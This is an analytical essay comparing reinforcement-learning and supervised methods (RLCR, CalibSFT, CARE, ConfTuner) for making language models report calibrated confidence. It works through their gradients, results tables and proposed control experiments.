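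ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, is in between, because it can train the model on 0.50 even when the model doesn't write it, but its gradient is still small for rare values. In the example, the push on 0.50 is +0.0126 if the answer is wrong and −0.0047 if it is right, which averages to the same 0.0040.

Even so, it nearly eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA without a preparatory stage, so a small gradient didn't prevent a large improvement. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less. The starting point would explain this difference if Qwen had given low values much less probability than Llama before training, which researchers could check directly.

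GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Wang and colleagues used, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For a group of eight, subtracting the average multiplies the expected gradient by 7/8. Dividing by the standard deviation scales every answer in the group equally, so it doesn't favour rare values over common ones.

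Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the overall size of the gradient much either when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all eight answers in a group report 0.95 confidence, RLCR's reward is 0.9975 for a right answer and −0.9025 for a wrong one. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.95 if half the answers are right and about 0.63 if only one is, so dividing by it increases the gradient by a factor of at most 1.6.

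The rescaling would help more in a group where every answer is wrong. If seven reports are 0.95 and one is 0.50, rescaling raises the advantage of the 0.50 report over the average from 0.57 to about 2.6. But when Wang and colleagues trained with RLCR and two of the other four methods, they discarded groups in which the answers were all right or all wrong, a common way to save computation. The training therefore skipped groups where low confidence would have been appropriate for every answer.

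### The starting distribution in real models

Wang and colleagues measured the confidence prior by sampling ten answers to each question in a large set of maths problems. They tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, which all reason before answering. Fewer than 5% of each model's confidence reports were below 0.5, and reports on wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

During training with RLCR and two similar methods, models gave fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average across the eight answers to each question. This is low for a scale with 101 values, but much more varied than the invented example, where eight reports would contain only 1.2 distinct values on average. The real models already switched among several high values, so the gradient could easily move probability from one to another, such as from 0.95 to 0.85. Raising the probability of a value such as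 0.3 would have been much slower.

This could explain why RLCR improves a model's average confidence more easily than it gets the model to lower its confidence on harder questions. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B got 91% of the questions right on MATH-500 and 52% on MinervaMath, a harder set of maths problems. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

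### A broader start before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy is CalibSFT, a round of supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each of 36,915 maths questions and gave each answer the target

0.5 × (success rate on the question) + 0.5 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

If the model gets a question right in 30 of its 50 attempts, each right answer has a target of 0.80 and each wrong answer has a target of 0.30. The average target is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, which equals the success rate. The targets reflect the difficulty of the question and still separate right answers from wrong ones.

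Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, training on all of them would have taught the model to use mostly the two ends of the scale. The researchers therefore drew 349 answers for each of the 100 target values. The model learned the confidence number from all the selected answers, but the reasoning only from the correct ones, to avoid copying mistakes.

Wang and colleagues prove that these targets preserve the best report under any strictly proper scoring rule. However, they train the confidence tokens with cross-entropy, which teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of targets. Suppose the model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on the question with a 60% success rate. Before any balancing, cross-entropy would teach it to write 0.80 for 60% of its answers and 0.30 for the rest, instead of always writing 0.60. This would worsen its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.30.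 Reinforcement learning could then correct this by favouring the values that receive higher rewards.

The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results on eight sets of maths questions, like those used in training, and eight sets on other subjects.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
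| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Starting from CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE by about 40% on both maths and other subjects. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 65.3% to 67.2% on maths and from 44.0% to 45.7% on other subjects. The four-point gain in AUROC on maths is unlikely to be chance, because the standard deviation across three repeated runs was less than half a point. The four other reinforcement-learning methods tested also had better average ECE and AUROC when they started from CalibSFT.

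The confidence reports became much more varied. On maths, the effective number of values was 6.9 after RLCR alone and 49.4 after CalibSFT and RLCR. This measure is the exponential of the entropy, and it equals the number of different values reported if all of them are equally common. The three most common values made up 68% of reports after RLCR alone and 21% after CalibSFT and RLCR.

This result is also a better test for an attractor. CalibSFT moves the model away from its usual values, and RLCR then trains it with the same reward as before. If training pulled the reports towards a few high numbers, they should have narrowed again. Instead, the effective number of values rose from about 30 after CalibSFT to 49 after RLCR. Wang and colleagues label the figure of 30 as coming from a single question set, but the accompanying count of distinct values, 85.62, isn't a whole number, so the figure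 is probably an average over the same eight sets.

The experiment ran only 160 steps of reinforcement learning, so it can't rule out a very slow return to the original concentration. But there's no sign of one, and the concentration seems to be a tendency that supervised training can replace.

### Why training can produce two extremes

Changing the reward is another way to get more varied reports, besides broadening the starting point. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) take this approach in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that rewards for individual answers push confidence towards 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, which in practice produces polarised reports.

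The first part of this argument is true of any single outcome, but over many outcomes the pushes balance at p, which is why the Brier score is proper. Polarisation can still appear if the model has few values to choose from. Suppose 0.95 and 0.10 are the only values it has an appreciable probability of writing. The better report is then whichever is closer to p, which changes from 0.10 to 0.95 when p passes 0.525. A model that followed this rule would report only these two values even if its chances of being right covered the whole range. At p = 0.5, it would write 0.10, even though 0.50 would earn a higher reward.

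Memorisation could have a similar effect. If a model sees the same training questions repeatedly, it may learn which ones it gets right, so that p is close to 0 or 1 for each. It might then keep giving extreme reports on new questions, where they aren't justified. Extreme reports can also be correct, when the model can identify its errors.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's histograms mainly show confidence reports clustered at high, round values, with little polarisation. On their maths training set, RLCR produces reports concentrated at values such as 0.8 and 0.9, with almost none near zero. Three other rewards for individual answers produce a small cluster near zero, but most of their reports are also high.

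### Rewards that compare answers

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method, CARE, rewards a confidence report according to how it compares with reports on other questions. It aims for high coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of answers a user can accept by setting a confidence cut-off while at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

During training, CARE sorts 384 recent answers by confidence and finds the cut-off τ that gives the highest coverage at a chosen error rate. An answer with confidence c gets a reward of size (c − τ)², which is positive if the answer is right and above the cut-off or wrong and below it, and negative otherwise. CARE does this for seven error rates between 0 and 25%.

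Suppose six answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, and the ones at 0.80 and 0.60 are wrong. If the user tolerates no errors, the cut-off is 0.85, so the wrong answer at 0.80 is correctly left out and earns +0.0025. If the user tolerates 20%, the cut-off is 0.75, because only one of the top five answers is wrong. The answer at 0.80 is then above the cut-off and earns −0.0025.

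This reward favours extreme reports more strongly than the Brier score does. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is (2p − 1)(c − τ)² when the reported confidence c is above the cut-off τ, and −(2p − 1)(c − τ)² when it is below. If the cut-off stays fixed, the best report is therefore 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5. In training, however, the cut-off moves as the reports change, and CARE has two separate rewards for variety.

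One of these variety rewards penalises crowded parts of the scale. The other is 1 − 2s, where s is the share of reports within 0.01 of the one being scored. In the example with three confidence values, this second reward is −0.94 for 0.95 and +0.96 for 0.50. CARE weights it the same as the Brier reward, but its push on 0.50 is about nine times as strong. The push is still proportional to how often the model writes 0.50, which is rare, but the larger reward offsets much of that reduction. It also makes the model write 0.10 more often, even though 0.10 is a poor report, so rewarding variety alone doesn't make confidence more accurate.

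Qwen2.5-7B's results after training on maths show how much each part contributes. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. A lower AURC is better. Like RLCR, CARE includes a Brier reward for each answer.

| Training | Coverage at 5% risk, maths | AURC, maths | AURC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.8% | 19.3% | 38.7% |
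| RLCR after a supervised start | 0.0% | 16.3% | 42.0% |
| CARE without the cut-off rewards | 16.3% | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| CARE without the penalty for crowding | 20.1% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| CARE without the reward for uniqueness | 30.2% | 13.2% | 33.5% |
| CARE without the Brier reward | 40.3% | 12.1% | 36.9% |
| CARE | 42.4% | 12.5% | 37.7% |

The rise in coverage from 0.8% to 42.4% partly reflects ties. If a model gives many answers its highest confidence and 6% of them are wrong, no cut-off can keep errors below 5%, so coverage is zero even if its confidence is otherwise informative. At a looser limit of 10%, coverage rose less, from 32.9% to 52.9%, and at 30% it was about 91% for both methods. But AUROC, which gives ties half credit, also rose from 0.678 to 0.837, so CARE did improve the ranking of answers.

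The two rewards for variety increased coverage on maths, but removing either one improved AURC on other subjects. Accuracy also rose in those runs, from 53.6% to about 60%, which accounts for at least some of the improvement in AURC.

The size and age of the comparison set also mattered. Cut-offs gave zero coverage at 5% risk when they were based on only 32 answers to one question, and also when they were based on 5,000 answers that included some from earlier training steps. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that the older answers no longer reflected what the model knew.

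CARE also worked when Qwen was trained on HotpotQA. Coverage at 5% risk rose from 34.7% to 74.7% on new HotpotQA questions and from 12.3% to 23.6% on other question sets. The gains were less consistent for the smaller Gemma 4 E2B. After the same training, its coverage rose from 0% to 58.2% on HotpotQA but fell from 7.8% to 5.0% on the other sets.

### How much the starting point explains

CARE succeeded without a supervised start, which rules out the strongest version of the explanation, that reinforcement learning can't escape a concentrated starting point. In earlier work, Bani-Harouni and colleagues also moved Llama-3-8B's confidence reports away from the top of an 11-point scale by reinforcement learning alone. A weaker version is still plausible, in which a concentrated start slows learning and makes some rewards less effective.

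RLCR alone greatly improved Qwen3-8B's confidence estimates. On maths, it raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 and lowered ECE by 0.20. Starting from CalibSFT raised AUROC by only another 0.04 and lowered ECE by another 0.06, so most of the improvement on familiar questions didn't require a broader starting distribution. On other subjects, however, CalibSFT improved calibration nearly as much as RLCR did.

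These final results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' training curves, where AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68 during RLCR and two similar methods. The researchers take this as a sign that the concentrated start prevented the models from learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. The curves may cover different questions from the final tests. For example, if they exclude questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, they leave out much of the benefit of separating easy questions from hard ones.

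More varied confidence reports weren't always more informative. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on other subjects from 0.657 to 0.612. A model can rank answers well with only a few confidence values if it assigns them to the right answers. A reinforcement-learning method adapted from Bani-Harouni and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.811 on maths with an effective 3.5 values.

Some of CalibSFT's benefit on unfamiliar questions may come from lower confidence in general. Starting RLCR from CalibSFT reduced the final ECE on other subjects by 0.13 but raised AUROC by only 0.02. On the easy maths problems in GSM8K, lower confidence made calibration worse. Qwen3-8B got about 95% of these right, and CalibSFT alone raised its ECE from 0.034 to 0.306. With so few wrong answers, a calibration error that large must be mostly underconfidence. RLCR then lowered ECE to 0.028.

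In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's results, RLCR still performed poorly after a supervised start. Coverage at 5% risk was 0.0% with the supervised start and 0.8% without it, while AURC improved on maths but got worse on other subjects. However, the supervised start was the short warm-up from Damani and colleagues' original method, which taught the model to write analyses of its uncertainty. It didn't use balanced confidence targets, so it may not have broadened the starting distribution of confidence. The result shows only that supervised training before RLCR isn't enough by itself.

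### Better targets, more data or reasoning about doubt

CalibSFT changes the range of numbers a model writes and also teaches it which answers should get high or low confidence, so the training might help even if its targets covered only a few values.

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of targets on the same 2,700 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. One alternative to CalibSFT's targets used the question's success rate for both answers. These targets were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, about as widely as CalibSFT's, but the trained model had an AUROC of 0.735 on maths, compared with 0.797 for CalibSFT. Another alternative used token probabilities, and 91% of its targets were between 0.7 and 0.9. The model trained on them had an AUROC of 0.747, slightly higher than with success rates. The information in the targets about each answer seems to have mattered more for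 AUROC than how widely the targets were spread.

The test of balanced sampling gave a similar result. Without balancing, the trained model put 76% of its reports at the extremes, compared with 14% with balancing, and its effective number of values was 3.3, compared with about 30. Yet the unbalanced version did better on AUROC (0.817 against 0.799) and Brier score (0.166 against 0.173), and worse only on ECE (0.164 against 0.142). Both tests measured the models before reinforcement learning, so they don't show which version would have been the better starting point.

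CalibSFT also used more data and computation. Sampling its training answers took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 that Wang and colleagues estimate for a full run of RLCR, and the comparison model got nothing to make up for the difference. The supervised data also included questions that the model had failed in all 50 attempts, the kind that RLCR's training mostly discarded. Those questions can't be the whole explanation, because another method, C3RL, kept them and still benefited greatly from a CalibSFT start, which lowered its ECE on maths from 0.281 to 0.144.

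A different task might lead a model to state intermediate confidence without a special starting point. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write several possible answers in one reply, with a confidence for each. The reward extends RLCR's to a set of answers, and the paper describes no supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. In one example about a patient's diagnosis, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30.

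A single published example can't show how often the model used such values or whether they were accurate. The numbers add up to 1, even though several diagnoses can count as correct in that dataset, so the model may have just divided 100% among its answers. But the example suggests that thinking about alternatives, or just having to rate three of them, can lead a model to give numbers it seldom uses for a single answer.

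This would also fit Wang and colleagues' explanation. If asking for three answers makes 0.3 a common report before training starts, reinforcement learning can reward it often. The new format would then have broadened the starting distribution, as CalibSFT does, but without the 1.8 million sampled answers.

### The missing comparisons

The most direct test would start reinforcement learning from both the balanced and the unbalanced versions of CalibSFT. Their answers and targets come from the same pool, but the balanced version begins with about nine times as many effective values. If a broad start helps, RLCR should improve the balanced version much more than the unbalanced one.

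Researchers should also shuffle the balanced targets among the answers before the supervised stage. The model would then learn to write numbers across the whole scale without learning anything about which answers are right. Cacioli's distillation study included a shuffled control but did not follow it with reinforcement learning. If RLCR worked as well after shuffled training as after CalibSFT, the wider range of stated confidence would be enough to explain the benefit. If it worked no better than from the original model, the information the targets carry about which answers are right would be the more likely cause.

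The opposite starting point would be narrow but informative. For example, a model could be trained to state a confidence of 0.90 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones. It could rank its answers well but would rarely state a confidence below 0.5. If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, RLCR would then have difficulty lowering the model's confidence on hard questions.

An experimenter could separate the effects of small gradients and missing samples by training two copies of the same model, one with RLCR's sampled reward for the confidence number and one with ConfTuner's exact loss, while keeping the answers fixed. Both methods have the same expected gradient on each value, so if the exact loss worked better, that would suggest sampling is the main obstacle. Running RLCR alone with as much computation as CalibSFT and RLCR use together would show whether the original model eventually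 catches up with the one that had CalibSFT first.

CARE needs similar tests. Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed its two variety rewards one at a time but never both, so it isn't clear whether the cut-off rewards alone could spread out the reported confidence values. Starting CARE from a model trained with CalibSFT would show whether the two methods solve the same problem. If both work by making rare values more common, combining them should add little.
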